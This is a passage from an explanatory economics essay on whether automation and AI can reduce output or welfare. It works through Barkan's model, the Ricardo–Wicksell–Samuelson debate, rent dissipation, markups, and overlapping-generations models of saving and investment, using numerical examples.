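which gives x ≈ 1.9. By their own utility function, 1.9 units make up for the loss of 45.8 in wages. The owners gain 5.4 from the transition, so they could pay the workers off and keep 3.5. Output has fallen by two-fifths and the economy could make everybody better off.

This changes the earlier conclusion about redistribution, because households in the model would not need the owners to replace all their lost wages.

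Under competition, the owners' gain always covers the workers' loss. The wage equals what the last hour of labour is worth to both the firm and the household, so giving up that hour leaves the two sides together no worse off. With the same numbers, competing firms' workers would need 2.6 units to make up their loss, and the owners gain 5.8. However, nothing in the model makes the owners share their gain.

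With a single firm, however, market power causes additional harm. Before automation, the firm's last unit of labour adds 2.38 to output while the household values its time at 2.18, so employment is already too low, and automation reduces it further. At A_auto = 1.05 the firm has gained 0.4, but the workers would need 0.95 to be as well off as before, so the two sides together are worse off, even counting the workers' extra free time. The firm's gain matches the workers' loss at about A_auto = 1.10. Automation can therefore lower output without market power, but in this example it lowers the total welfare of workers and owners only when the firm has market power.

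Oddly, these households would barely notice losing their whole income. This is because the example puts their wage only 9% above the point at which they would rather stay at home. That small gap also produces the 40% fall in output. Under Barkan's competitive version, the payment that makes up for losing all work is (r − 1)/(2r) of the lost wages, which is 8% at *r* = 1.2, 25% at *r* = 2 and 40% at *r* = 5. In the table of falls, output drops less as the harm to workers grows. If the reservation wage reflects people's tastes, workers would hardly mind automation that causes a catastrophic fall in output, and would be badly hurt by automation that leaves output almost unchanged.

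### Legal minimum wages and subsistence

Tastes are only one possible reason for a reservation wage. Barkan also mentions legal minimum wages and wages too low to live on. Both lead to a very different verdict and change the path of output.

If there is a legal minimum wage and everybody would be willing to work for less, hours stay the same as the wage falls, and output rises slowly. When the wage reaches the minimum, employers cannot legally lower it further. Unattended machines then undercut every worker equally, so all the jobs disappear at once. With *r* at 1.2, output rises to 1.7% above its starting level and then falls straight to 40% below it. With *r* at 2 or more, output still drops suddenly, but never below its starting level.

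The free time in this case is worth little to the people who get it, since they wanted the jobs. If the 21 units of labour in the one-firm example had no value to households outside work, making up for the lost wages would take 45.8, and the owners' gain of 5.4 would cover about an eighth of that. The same fall in output would then be a real loss nearly as large, and no transfer could make up for it.

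If the wage floor is what workers need to subsist, the fall in output understates the harm. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* points out that, without redistribution, displaced workers live by activities outside the market or starve. (Growing one's own food is also production, but GDP mostly excludes it.) The paper models this case with a negative c₀. Once its printed formula is corrected, households work more as the wage falls, because they have to earn a minimum, and stop working when they can no longer earn it. With *r* at 1.2, output rises to about 5% above its old level and then collapses. The paper's own parameter values cannot apply to this case, because a w_min of 2 would mean a subsistence requirement of 1,000 units in a country that produces 100.

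The right policy depends on which of these floors applies. A basic income, paid to everyone whether they work or not, acts like a higher c₀. It raises the reservation wage, so people leave work sooner and output falls further. This is harmless if the point is to let people stop doing work they don't value, though it leaves less output to tax. A wage subsidy has the opposite effect. Suppose the government taxes the owners of machines to keep workers' take-home pay at its level before automation. At *a* = 1.2, the owners gain 10% of starting output and the subsidy costs 8.3%, so they still come out ahead after the tax. Hours don't change and output rises by 1.7%. The owners' gain exceeds the cost of the subsidy for every value of *a* above 1. However, this calculation assumes a fixed stock of machines, so a tax on their earnings can't discourage anyone from building more.

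### Ricardo, Wicksell and Samuelson

Ricardo gave an early example in which a capitalist halves yearly production by building a machine but loses nothing. He attributed his own earlier mistake about machinery to the belief that gross income must rise whenever net income does. He thought workers who feared machinery were right in principle, but he did not want to discourage it, partly because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

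In 1901 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell gave an example about farms. Ten equal estates each employ 100 labourers at 500 shillings a year and produce crops worth 100,000 shillings, which leaves each landowner 50,000 after wages. A new method lets one estate produce crops worth 77,500 shillings with only 50 labourers. Its owner adopts the method because, although output is lower, the amount left after wages rises to 52,500.

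Ricardo would stop there, but Wicksell asked what the 50 dismissed labourers do next. They look for work, and wages fall to 450. At that wage each of the nine old estates hires five more people and the new estate takes back five, which raises output on every estate by 2,400 shillings. Total output is now 9 × 102,400 + 79,900 = 1,001,500, slightly more than the original million. Both kinds of estate now leave their owner 55,150, so nobody else has a reason to switch. Wicksell concluded that under free competition a technical improvement cannot reduce output, though it can reduce wages. Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, describes this as Ricardo's own model rebuilt with modern concepts to reach the opposite result.

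Wicksell's example assumes that all 1,000 labourers keep working at 450 shillings. Suppose instead that a labourer can't live on less than 500. Wages then can't fall, so the dismissals don't make the old method more profitable, and each of the ten owners does better by switching to the new one. Once all ten have switched, output is 775,000, a fall of 22.5%. The landowners have gained 5%, and 500 labourers have no work. Output in this example therefore falls, as Ricardo argued, when the wage is fixed, but not when the supply of labour is fixed, as Wicksell assumed.

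Wicksell recognised this difficulty and answered that wages can stay below subsistence if something else makes up the difference, as poor relief did for many English labourers at the end of the eighteenth century. He thought it better for landowners to let wages fall and make up the rest through charity than to insist on a living wage and leave people idle. This works like the wage subsidy, but with charity in place of a tax. Wicksell did not think that competition gave a fair result, and he called it a serious error to suppose that the largest possible output also satisfies everybody's needs as far as possible.

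According to Samuelson's 1988 proof in Ricardo's favour, Wicksell was wrong to think that output cannot fall in an efficient economy after a worthwhile invention. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and when the amount of labour can change, an economy can meet that condition even if total output falls. The proof uses an imaginary robot that lasts for one period and, as Hoon quotes it, "can do exactly the work of one man". Samuelson followed the proof a year later with an article called *Ricardo Was Right!*

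Ricardo's numbers need some further assumptions to come out exactly. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, reconstructed them and found that they work if the machine is useful only on land better than the worst in cultivation. Farming on the worst land fixes the rate of profit at 10%, so the machine doesn't change it, and landlords collect the extra yield as higher rent. If landlords spend that rent on handmade luxuries, they create jobs. Once the extra rent reaches 8,250 a year, it employs 7,500 people, as many as the machine put out of work. Ricardo also remarked that workers do better when the rich keep servants than when they buy fine clothes. Freni and Salvadori argue that the strong assumptions isolate the effect and do not show that it is rare.

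Wages, and so hours, may not recover as an economy grows richer, although Ricardo expected new savings to bring them back up. Hoon puts a robot like Samuelson's into a modern growth model with a fixed working day, in which owners can convert machines into robots and back, as Barkan's firms can. Wages drop as soon as the robots arrive and stay at the lower level for good, even though the stock of capital keeps growing. This is because owners divide the capital between machines and robots so that both earn the same return, and the number of machines for each worker, human or robot, never rises. Output grows in that model because hours can't fall. If people could cut their hours, they would have no reason to raise them again.

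This result depends on robots that replace people. Hoon also studies robots that make each person more productive, such as software that searches medical databases for a doctor. With these robots, wages may fall or rise at first, but they then grow steadily with the stock of robots. People in Barkan's model work less only when the wage falls, so AI of this kind gives them no lasting reason to do so.

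## When a firm saves more than the economy does

Output falls in Barkan's model because people work less. Automation can also leave an economy worse off when everyone keeps working the same hours, if some jobs pay workers more than they could produce elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns 25 an hour and would produce 18 an hour in the next best job, and a machine can do the worker's current job for 20 an hour. The firm switches to the machine and saves 5. The economy spends 20 to free a worker who then produces 18, so it loses 2. The worker's pay drops by 7, of which 5 goes to the firm and 2 is the economy's loss.

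### The gain from automating a task

Write w for the wage, m for what it costs to have a machine do the work, and v for what the worker would produce elsewhere, which economists call the opportunity cost of the worker's time. Then

firm's gain = w − m

economy's gain = v − m = (w − m) − (w − v)

In a perfectly competitive labour market, v equals w, so the two gains are the same. If the wage is higher than v, the economy's gain is the firm's saving minus the premium w − v, which economists call a rent. Firms automate whenever m is below w, but the economy gains only if m is below v. In the example, any machine that costs between 18 and 25 raises profit but makes the economy poorer.

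According to Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), workers may earn rents because employers pay extra to keep them working hard, unions bargain for higher pay, or licensing rules keep other workers out. A monopsonist such as Barkan's single firm has a similar reason to automate too much, because an extra worker costs it more than the wage.

A pay cut to 19 an hour would leave both sides better off than using the machine, since the firm would pay less than 20 and the worker would earn more than 18. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that their argument fails where firms and workers bargain this efficiently. It holds only if wages don't fall far enough to save the job, perhaps because a national union contract sets them.

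High pay can also compensate for unpleasant work rather than being a rent. If the job is dangerous and the extra 7 only makes up for the danger, the worker loses nothing by moving to a safer job at 18, and the economy gains the full 5. Any estimate of the loss from automation therefore has to separate the two.

### So-so automation

The damage is greatest when the machine is barely cheaper than the worker. If the machine costs 24, the firm in the example saves 1 and the economy loses 6. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) call technology with such limited benefits "so-so automation", a term from Acemoglu's earlier work with Restrepo. One of their examples is the self-checkout till. The shop saves a cashier's wage, but customers now do the scanning, and the shop does not pay for their time.

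So-so automation can hurt workers even where no job pays a premium. If the worker in the example could produce 25 an hour elsewhere, a machine costing 24 an hour would make the economy only 1 an hour better off. That gain is too small to create much demand for labour in other tasks, while the displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs. Early car factories also automated, but they raised productivity so much that steel, oil and repair businesses grew with them and hired people.

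In an MIT Sloan article, Acemoglu also gives the example of Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant. The attempt led to delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later admitted it was a mistake. This failure is less worrying because a firm that loses money on its machines has good reason to get rid of them, whereas a shop that saves a little on cashiers will keep its self-checkout tills.

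### Rent dissipation in the United States since 1980

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, production consists of many tasks, and firms give each task to whichever workers or machines do it most cheaply. Some tasks pay workers a fixed percentage more than similar people earn elsewhere. Because of this premium, firms hire too few people for those tasks. When a new technology arrives, firms also tend to automate those tasks first, because machines save them the most money there.

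In the model, getting rid of overpaid jobs makes the economy less efficient. Firms hire for a task until the last worker adds only as much as the wage. Where the wage is high, they stop sooner, so the last worker adds more to output than a similar worker elsewhere. Automation moves people out of these jobs into ones where they add less, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call rent dissipation.

To measure it, they compared 500 groups of US workers, sorted by education, age, sex, ethnicity and immigrant status, between 1980 and 2016. They estimated how many tasks each group had lost to machines, based on how far automation had cut labour's share of income in 49 industries and how much of the routine work in those industries the group did. Workers in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale had lost 15 to 20% of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees had lost few.

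If automation removes the well-paid jobs within a group, pay should fall most for its better-paid members, because those at the bottom have no wage premium to lose. In the data, for every 10 percentage points of tasks that a group lost, pay fell by about 16% in the lower part of the group and by 25 to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, pay fell only about as much as at the bottom, as the model predicts if machines cannot do some of the best-paid jobs.

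In a second test, Acemoglu and Restrepo examined the jobs that people left. They identified high-rent jobs by what each industry and occupation paid similar people, how much pay workers lost after a layoff, and how rarely people quit. The quit rate helps to rule out the possibility that higher pay only compensates for unpleasant work, because people have no special reason to stay in an unpleasant job that pays fairly. The jobs lost to automation had paid between 19% and 45% more than the workers could earn elsewhere, with a central estimate of 35%.

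The share of the firms' saving that the economy loses is (w − v) / (w − m). If a job pays 35% more than the alternative, the premium is 26% of its wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines save firms 30% of the wage, the figure they had found for industrial robots. The economy should therefore lose about 26/30 of the saving, or 86%. Their full calculation, which also accounts for displaced workers competing with other groups, gives a similar result.

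| Premium over pay elsewhere | Premium as a share of the wage | Share of the saving lost (simple formula) | Share of the saving lost (full calculation) | Net effect on TFP, 1980–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 56% | 60% | +1.3% |
| 35% | 26% | 86% | 90% | +0.3% |
| 50% | 33% | 111% | more than all of it | −0.5% |

Without the premiums, automation would have raised TFP by 3% over the whole period. The estimate that rent dissipation offset 60 to 90% of the gains comes from the first two rows.

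The net effect is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small change in either can change it a lot. By the simple formula, the economy would have lost about 65% of the gain if machines had saved firms 40%, and TFP would have fallen if they had saved 20%. Acemoglu and Restrepo apply the robot figure to all automation because they lack data on other kinds. The 20% premium has some support because it comes from the pay of the same people before and after a layoff, which rules out unmeasured differences in skill between workers as an explanation.

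In *Study*, an MIT News article on the research, Dizikes (2026) quotes Acemoglu as saying that badly aimed automation is one possible reason for weak US productivity growth. It can only be a small reason, because US TFP rose by 30% over these years and would have risen by about 33% if automation had delivered its full 3%, a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that automation raised GDP by 14.4% over the period but consumption by only about 0.5%. GDP can rise much more than consumption because it counts new machines as output. In the example of the worker who earns 25, GDP falls by 2 if the firm's 20 goes on electricity and other things that it uses up. If the 20 pays for making a machine that lasts for years, GDP counts it as investment and rises by the 18 that the worker now produces elsewhere, although there is 2 less to consume.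 GDP can therefore grow strongly while nearly all the extra output goes into machines.

### New tasks

Technology does more than automate jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute almost all of the 30% rise in TFP to other technologies, such as better tools for workers, improvements to machines that already did a job, and inventions that create new tasks for people. None of these directly pushes people out of well-paid jobs, and new tasks can reverse the loss. If people who used to produce 18 an hour move into jobs created by AI where they produce 25, the economy gains 7 an hour for each of them.

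Many occupations that grew fast in recent decades, such as network engineering and software programming, did not exist 80 years ago. But Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the creation of new tasks slowed after about 1970 while automation sped up, so new tasks may not appear soon enough to offset the next losses from automation.

The US estimates stop in 2016, before generative AI. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found premiums similar to those in factory work among the jobs that graduates lost to automation, so AI that takes over office work could waste part of its gains in the same way. They also found inconclusive evidence that rent dissipation was stronger early in the period. That would make sense if firms automate the highest-rent jobs first, and it suggests that the losses could be large again when AI reaches jobs that earlier machines could not do.

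### Slow and costly job changes

The model so far assumes that a displaced worker starts another job immediately. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) studies an economy in which people change jobs slowly and cannot borrow much in the meantime. Suppose a worker who earns 25 an hour is replaced by a machine that costs 20 an hour, and could produce and earn 23 an hour elsewhere. Once the worker has a new job, the economy is 3 an hour better off. But if the worker is unemployed for half of the first year, their output averages only 11.5 an hour over that year, which leaves the economy 8.5 an hour worse off. The later gains of 3 an hour don't make up for that loss until the fourth year.

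A worker who cannot borrow against future earnings has to cut spending by more than half at once instead of spreading the loss over many years. Beraja and Zorzi show that firms automate too much because they don't take into account that automation lowers workers' incomes early on, just when those workers run out of ways to borrow. This happens even if the old wage included no rent.

In the quantitative version of Beraja and Zorzi's model, a government that considerably slows automation raises welfare by 4%, even if it has no preference for redistribution. Slowing automation still brings important gains when the government already pays generous benefits. The 4% is a gain in welfare, not output, so it isn't comparable with the TFP losses from rent dissipation. A slower pace also postpones the output that automation would eventually add.

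### Markups and the movement of workers between firms

Rents are one way in which prices can fail to reflect true costs. Baqaee and Farhi worked out what a better technology does when there are many such distortions. With fixed amounts of labour and capital,

change in output = technology effect + change in allocative efficiency

The technology effect is what the improvement adds to output if every producer keeps the same share of each input. The change in allocative efficiency is the output gained or lost as people and materials move between producers. In an efficient economy, this reallocation has no effect on output for small changes, so only the technology effect remains, as in Hulten's theorem. Otherwise it can raise or lower output.

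In the simplest case, firms use only labour and charge different markups. Suppose two firms, X and Y, each have half of all sales and pay 20 for an hour of work. X sells an hour's output for 30 and Y sells it for 20, so X has a markup of 1.5 and Y has none. Y then becomes 1% more productive and cuts its price by 1%. Some customers switch from X to Y, and each hour of work that moves with them produces goods worth 20 instead of 30.

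How many customers switch depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of the two quantities sold changes when the price ratio changes by 1%. The formula that Baqaee and Farhi derived gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if only Y improves by 1% | Output if only X improves by 1% | Output if both improve by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5% | +0.5% | +1% |
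| 4 | +0.2% | +0.8% | +1% |
| 8 | −0.2% | +1.2% | +1% |

Total output can thus fall because a firm has become more productive, even though everyone works the same hours as before. This requires the firm to have a markup well below the average and customers who switch easily. If AI makes all firms equally more productive, customers don't switch and total output rises by the full productivity gain.

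In the United States, the opposite has mostly happened. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that about half of TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 came from workers and other resources moving to high-markup firms. They call their results tentative because they relied on data for listed companies and had to estimate how those companies trade with one another. Still, AI that mainly helps large and very profitable firms might raise output by more than Hulten's theorem predicts, though it would also concentrate profits.

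AI could also change the markups. If better price comparison or new AI-based competitors forced X to cut its markup by 1%, output in the example would rise by 0.4% at an elasticity of 4, even though neither firm had become more productive. But if a firm with a below-average markup cut it further, the firm would draw workers from places where their work is worth more, and output would fall.

Baqaee and Farhi's basic framework leaves out the entry of new firms, which probably makes its outlook too pessimistic. Later work by Baqaee and colleagues found that new firms add more to the economy than they earn in profit, because their entry moves resources towards high-markup firms and they earn nothing from that shift.

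### Taking customers from rivals

A firm that improves its technology has no reason to consider these movements of workers. Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, proves that when a firm is small in its market and chooses its own price or quantity, its profit rises by roughly the cost it saves, whether the workers it attracts were worth more or less where they worked before.

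Small firms usually have lower markups than large ones, so a small firm that grows tends to draw workers from jobs where they produced more value. In Okumura's estimates for US listed companies in 2015, this loss comes from the growth of innovators with less than 5% of their market, which account for 40% of research and development. If nobody else learned anything from their research, more than 90% of it would return less than it costs society.

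But other firms do learn from it. When Okumura includes estimates of how far knowledge spreads between firms, the return to society from patenting firms' R&D is 6.24 times the firms' own return. Some of the value of innovators' extra output also goes to customers and to other firms further along the supply chain. On average, then, these innovating firms gain much less than the economy does. A firm that only buys an AI tool probably creates less new knowledge for others, so this reply is weaker for adoption than for research.

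Some uses of AI hardly change what a firm can make and mainly win customers from other firms. Suppose two insurers share a market equally, and an AI system for targeting the other's customers costs 5 a year. If only one insurer buys the system, that insurer takes 10 a year of profit from its rival. Each insurer therefore does better by buying, whatever the other does. Once both have bought it, they share the market as before and each is 5 a year poorer. The economy uses up resources worth 10 a year and may get nothing for them, unless the competition also brings customers lower prices or policies that suit them better.

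Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, find this pattern in a model of competing firms that replace staff with AI. Each firm expects better AI to win it a larger share of the market, but its rivals use better AI too, so the gains cancel. They call this the Red Queen effect. Firms in the model already automate too much because each ignores the customers its rivals lose when it lays off staff, and better AI increases the excess. Neither new firms entering the market nor falling wages removes it.

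Companies that develop AI models face the same conflict. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares what a more capable model is worth to the company that builds it with what it is worth to society. The company gains more than society to the extent that the model takes profit from rivals, and less to the extent that customers benefit without paying for it. Which of these effects is larger does not depend on how strongly customers respond to capability, because a stronger response increases both effects.

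## When lower wages reduce saving and investment

In Barkan's model the number of machines never changes. Real firms build new machines when people save enough to pay for them, and changes in the number of machines can make a small gain from automation large or wipe it out. Better automation raises the income of machine owners and lowers wages, so its effect on investment depends on whether owners or workers do the saving.

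### Machines that pay for more machines

Take the version of Barkan's model with competing firms and let firms turn one unit of product into one new machine. To isolate the effect of saving, suppose that everybody works the same hours whatever the wage. A fraction δ of the machines wears out each year. If unattended machines make everything, output is A_auto × K, and if the owners save a fraction s of it, capital grows each year by

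growth of K = s × A_auto − δ

Each new unattended machine adds A_auto to output no matter how many machines there already are, so growth can continue without limit even if A_auto stops improving. Economists call this an AK economy, after the formula for its output.

Suppose workers and 300 machines produce 100 units of output a year. Each year 5% of the machines wear out, and replacing them takes 15 units. With α at one half, workers and owners each receive 50. Firms start to automate once an unattended machine can produce a sixth of a unit a year. If automation improves until each unattended machine can produce 0.2 units, 20% above that threshold, total wages fall to 41.7, owners' income rises to 60, and output rises at once to 101.7.

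Suppose the owners had been paying for the replacements by saving 30% of their income. They now invest 18 a year, which is 3 more than the economy needs to replace its machines. Capital and the owners' income both grow by 1% a year (0.3 × 0.2 − 0.05) forever.

Now suppose workers had been funding the investment by saving 30% of their wages. They now invest only 12.5, and the stock of machines shrinks to 250, the number that 12.5 a year can maintain. Output ends up at 91.7, about 8% lower than before, even though the technology is better and everybody works as much.

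| Who saves | Automation 20% above the threshold | Automation at three times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| (Output just after the improvement) | 101.7 | 166.7 |
| Owners, 30% of their income | grows without limit, by 1% a year in the long run | grows without limit, by 10% a year in the long run |
| Everybody, 15% of all income | settles at 104.2 | grows without limit, by 2.5% a year in the long run |
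| Workers, 30% of their wages | settles at 91.7 | settles at 66.7 |

All three economies start identical and invest 15% of output in new machines. If everyone saves at the same rate, a modest improvement in automation changes the level of output but does not produce lasting growth, which begins when A_auto passes twice the threshold.

If only workers save, better automation can make the final outcome worse, depending partly on α. When α, capital's share, is one third, output ends up at most 6% below its starting level, and it ends up above that level once A_auto passes four times the threshold. Either way, output stops growing unless A_auto keeps improving.

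Saving by owners would also help the economy recover from the slump that follows when people stop working. If everybody stopped working in this example, output would be 60, and all of it would go to owners. Without further improvements in automation, output would take about fifty years to return to 100 if owners saved 30% of it, and about ten years if they saved half.

### Overlapping generations

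The main reason economists give for why only workers would save is the life cycle. In an overlapping-generations model, each person lives for two periods of about thirty years each. Young people work, spend part of their wage and save the rest. Old people live on those savings and spend them all before they die. At any moment, one young and one old generation are alive.

In this kind of economy the old own all the machines, because they bought them with what they saved when young. They use up their wealth in retirement, so the next generation's machines have to be bought with savings from wages, even though everyone plans ahead.

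*A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, 2018) put the same two technologies as Barkan's paper into such a model six years earlier. In the example below, capital's share in the old technology is one third, young people save 30% of their wage, and machines last for one period. Robots are barely worth using at first, and then their productivity doubles.

| | Before | When robots improve | Every later period |
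|---|---|---|---|
| Wages of the young | 66.7 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| Income of the old | 33.3 | 66.7 | 47.1 |
| Output | 100 | 113.8 | 94.3 |
| Saved for new machines | 20 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The people who are old when robots improve do very well, because they earned high wages when young and now get twice the income from their machines. Everyone born later earns less when young and somewhat more when old. In the model, their lifetime welfare falls as much as it would from a 13% cut in consumption.

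Better robots do not always hurt later generations. A 1% improvement lowers the wage by α/(1 − α) per cent and raises the return on savings by 1%. People who save a fraction s of their wage give the return a weight of s, so later generations lose if

α / (1 − α) > s

With α at one third they lose if they save less than half of their wage.

A government can prevent the loss by taxing the old and giving the young a grant equal to the fall in their wage, which is 19.5 in the example. The young then have 66.7 again and save 20, so output stays at 113.8 instead of dropping to 94.3. The old keep 47.1 after the tax, more than the 33.3 they had before robots improved, and every generation gains. This calculation relies on people saving the same fraction of their income whatever the return, so the tax doesn't discourage saving.

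In an earlier and richer version, *Robots: Curse or Blessing?*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda found that, for some parameter values, small improvements in robots reduce long-run welfare but large ones raise it. So a bad first experience with automation would not show that the eventual outcome will be bad.

### Lower wages and fewer skills

Smarter machines may also reduce what young people spend on their own training. In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) assume that young workers are unskilled and divide their savings between machines and training, both of which earn them money when they are older. Machines do the work of unskilled workers but need skilled workers to design and run them. Smarter machines therefore raise the pay of older workers and lower the pay of young ones, who then have less to spend on training.

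In the paper's example, machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive. The wage of the young falls from 5.10 to 2.53, and later generations earn less still. (The paper gives the exponent on unskilled work as 0.5, but its wages and labour share of 68% require 0.6, which the following figures use.) Output first jumps from 18 to 52, but over the next two generations the stock of machines halves, skills fall by more than two-thirds, and output settles at about 23.

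Output therefore ends up a quarter higher than at the start, but later generations are as badly off as if they had lost a fifth of their lifetime consumption. This result concerns how the gains are divided between generations. It holds only if machines can replace unskilled workers much more easily than anything can replace skilled ones. If all inputs are equally easy to substitute for one another, better machines raise unskilled wages.

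*Robots Are Us*, a 2015 paper by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, applies the same reasoning to software. In Imas's description, its economy produces corn, which is made with machines and code, and "prayers", which stand for personal services that only people can provide. Some workers can write code and the rest can only produce prayers.

In the model, the technology improves when code lasts longer. At first this makes programmers more valuable, so their wages rise and so does saving. But old code accumulates and competes with new code, until most of the remaining programming work is maintenance. Programmers then switch to saying prayers, which lowers pay for that work too. Young workers of both kinds save less, so the economy has fewer machines to use with its growing stock of code.

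In one simulation that Imas reports, people save 20% of their income, and the share of code that survives from one period to the next rises from 0 to 0.7. National income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting point. The capital stock shrinks by 65%, wages fall by 25%, and long-run welfare drops by 16.5%. With a saving rate of 85%, the same increase in code survival raises welfare permanently.

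People's saving rates are much closer to 0.2 than to 0.85, which makes the bad outcome look like the realistic one. But in both simulations all saving comes from wages, so the high rate partly stands in for savers that the model leaves out.

Imas doubts that automation will reduce output this way. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments and pension funds plenty of time to react to a shortage of capital, and the services that people provide may expand to employ displaced workers. But he points out that the mechanism can operate whenever automation moves income from people who save a lot to people who save little, even without overlapping generations or prayers.

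### Automation without long-run growth

The clearest case in which automation fails to raise long-run growth comes from Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*. Output in their model is

Y = K^α × (N + P)^(1−α)

N is the number of workers, K is traditional capital, and P is the stock of robots, each of which does exactly the work of one person. Young people divide their savings between robots and traditional capital, and they buy both only if both earn the same return. With α at one third, the returns are equal when the economy has two workers or robots for every unit of traditional capital. Savers keep to that ratio, so doubling K also doubles N + P and therefore output. This is an AK economy, in which nothing on the production side prevents lasting growth.

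Growth nevertheless stops, and Gasteiger and Prettner describe automation in this setting as "digging its own grave". The wage never rises, for the same reason as in Hoon's model of robots that replace people, and each young person saves a constant fraction of it. Every generation therefore leaves the next with the same amount of capital per person, and output per person stays constant.

When workers' own productivity improves steadily, the model economy grows at exactly the same rate, and automation adds nothing to that rate. This result also holds when people work for two periods before they retire. In that version, middle-aged people save some of their income from capital, but they spend all their wealth before they die, so no family's wealth ever builds up.

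Taxing robots and giving the revenue to the young doesn't restart growth either. It raises the level of output slightly, because savers shift from robots to traditional capital, which raises wages. In the main simulation, the best tax rate for welfare is 55%, but long-run output rises by at most about 0.1%, since robots make up less than 1% of the capital stock. If only one country introduced the tax, it might also drive capital abroad.

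Gasteiger and Prettner also report that growth fails when parents leave bequests, but this finding is much weaker. The young then have income from inherited capital and save part of it, so the condition for growth is again that s × A_auto exceeds δ, except that a period is now a whole generation, in which all capital wears out. Whether this condition holds depends on how productive capital is, and the paper sets the economy's general level of productivity at 1. With the paper's other values, somebody who invests 100 gets back only 53 a generation later, so wealth unsurprisingly does not accumulate.

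If productivity were just over five times as high, the same person would get back about 267, a return of 4% a year, and the economy would grow forever. If parents cared about their children as much as about themselves, a return of about 2% a year would be enough. But when all saving comes from wages, no level of productivity is high enough to make growth last forever.

### Savers who reinvest their returns

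Most growth models assume a household that plans as if it will live forever, to represent a family that passes its wealth on. This household saves from both wages and capital income, and it saves more when the return is higher.

In the example with 300 machines, suppose the owners are long-lived households who are just patient enough to keep the stock of machines constant before automation. In the standard version of such a model, capital eventually grows at the rate A_auto − δ − ρ, where ρ measures impatience. Growth is zero at the threshold, so ρ is 11.7%. After the 20% improvement, capital eventually grows by 3.3% a year. The economy would reach only 1% a year if the owners still saved 30% of their income, but they now save 42%.

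In the overlapping-generations models, a higher return has no such effect. Young people may want to save more when machines are scarce and earn high returns, but they can save only from their wages, and the old, who receive those returns, spend them.

Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI*, argues that single-agent models leave out the main danger, because a single agent can't gain at the expense of its own descendants. This is a fair criticism of what those models show about welfare, but it is less convincing as a forecast of investment. For investment, it matters whether the owners of capital reinvest their income, not how many generations a model contains.

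The overlapping-generations results also depend on automation lowering wages. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, studies a life-cycle economy in which AI can do some of workers' tasks but makes workers more productive overall. Better AI then raises output, wages and the return on capital. Wages fall only if AI and workers are much closer substitutes than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates come from earlier technologies and may not apply to AI that can do a whole job.

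### Who saves in practice

Gasteiger and Prettner do not predict stagnation. They think data should decide between the two kinds of model, and some evidence supports each.

People build up wealth during their working lives. According to *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times*, the young mostly own their labour and save, while the old mostly own financial wealth and tend to spend it. Income has also shifted towards older people, at least among men. Sachs and Kotlikoff find that in 1950 the median income of American men aged 45–54 was 4% higher than that of men aged 25–34, and by 2011 it was 41% higher. For women, the ratio of older to younger incomes rose until 1970 and then fell slightly. Machines are only one possible cause, and Sachs and Kotlikoff also name competition from low-paid workers abroad.

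But wages pay for only part of investment. Firms also save, by keeping profits they could have paid out to shareholders. Retirement Income Journal's *The best of recent economic research* summarises a study that found corporate saving rose from less than 10% of world GDP around 1980 to nearly 15% in the 2010s, and increased in all ten of the largest economies. That alone would pay to replace every machine in the example. Corporate saving comes out of capital income, and it grew over decades in which profits took a larger share of income.

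Output ends up lower only if owners save very little. In the example, suppose workers and owners both save and together still invest 15 a year before automation. After the 20% improvement, output ends up above its old level as long as owners save more than an eighth of their income.

Shareholders could in principle offset corporate saving by spending more out of their own wealth, as retirees in the model would, but they would have to do so on a very large scale. Imas cites evidence that wealthy people spend a smaller share of extra income than workers do, while the overlapping-generations models assume the opposite about the owners of capital.

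He therefore proposes giving every citizen a share of the country's capital that they cannot sell, through a fund like Alaska's, which pays dividends to residents. Young people would then have some capital income to save when wages fall.

### The AI build-out

Private investment in AI in the United States reached about $286 billion in 2025, according to Stanford figures that Yango cites. The companies building data centres pay for them out of profits, by borrowing and by selling shares. Some of that money comes from pension funds, and so from past wages, but the investment does not depend on what young workers can save this year.

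This shows that firms can finance a very large investment in automation without waiting for workers to save for it. It doesn't settle what would happen after a large fall in wages, because no such fall has happened yet and investors are investing because they expect profits, not spending the returns of an economy that has already automated.

Barkan kept capital fixed because technology may improve much faster than firms can build machines, but the build-out also shows that the stock of AI hardware is far from fixed. Anton Korinek and a co-author, again cited by Yango, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. If spending had always grown at that rate, each year's purchases would exceed those of all previous years combined.

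The same estimates have the quality-adjusted output of AI growing by more than 2,000% a year, which is at least 21 times as much each year from about 2.4 times the spending. Output per dollar of computing therefore rose roughly ninefold a year. So the technology did improve much faster than firms added hardware, as Barkan's argument requires. (The output here is the work of AI models adjusted for quality, and its value to the economy need not have grown nearly as fast.)

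For output to fall as Barkan describes, firms must also convert machines that people already use. But in the years when AI improved fastest, firms were mainly building new machines for it.

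## When spending falls short of what the economy can produce

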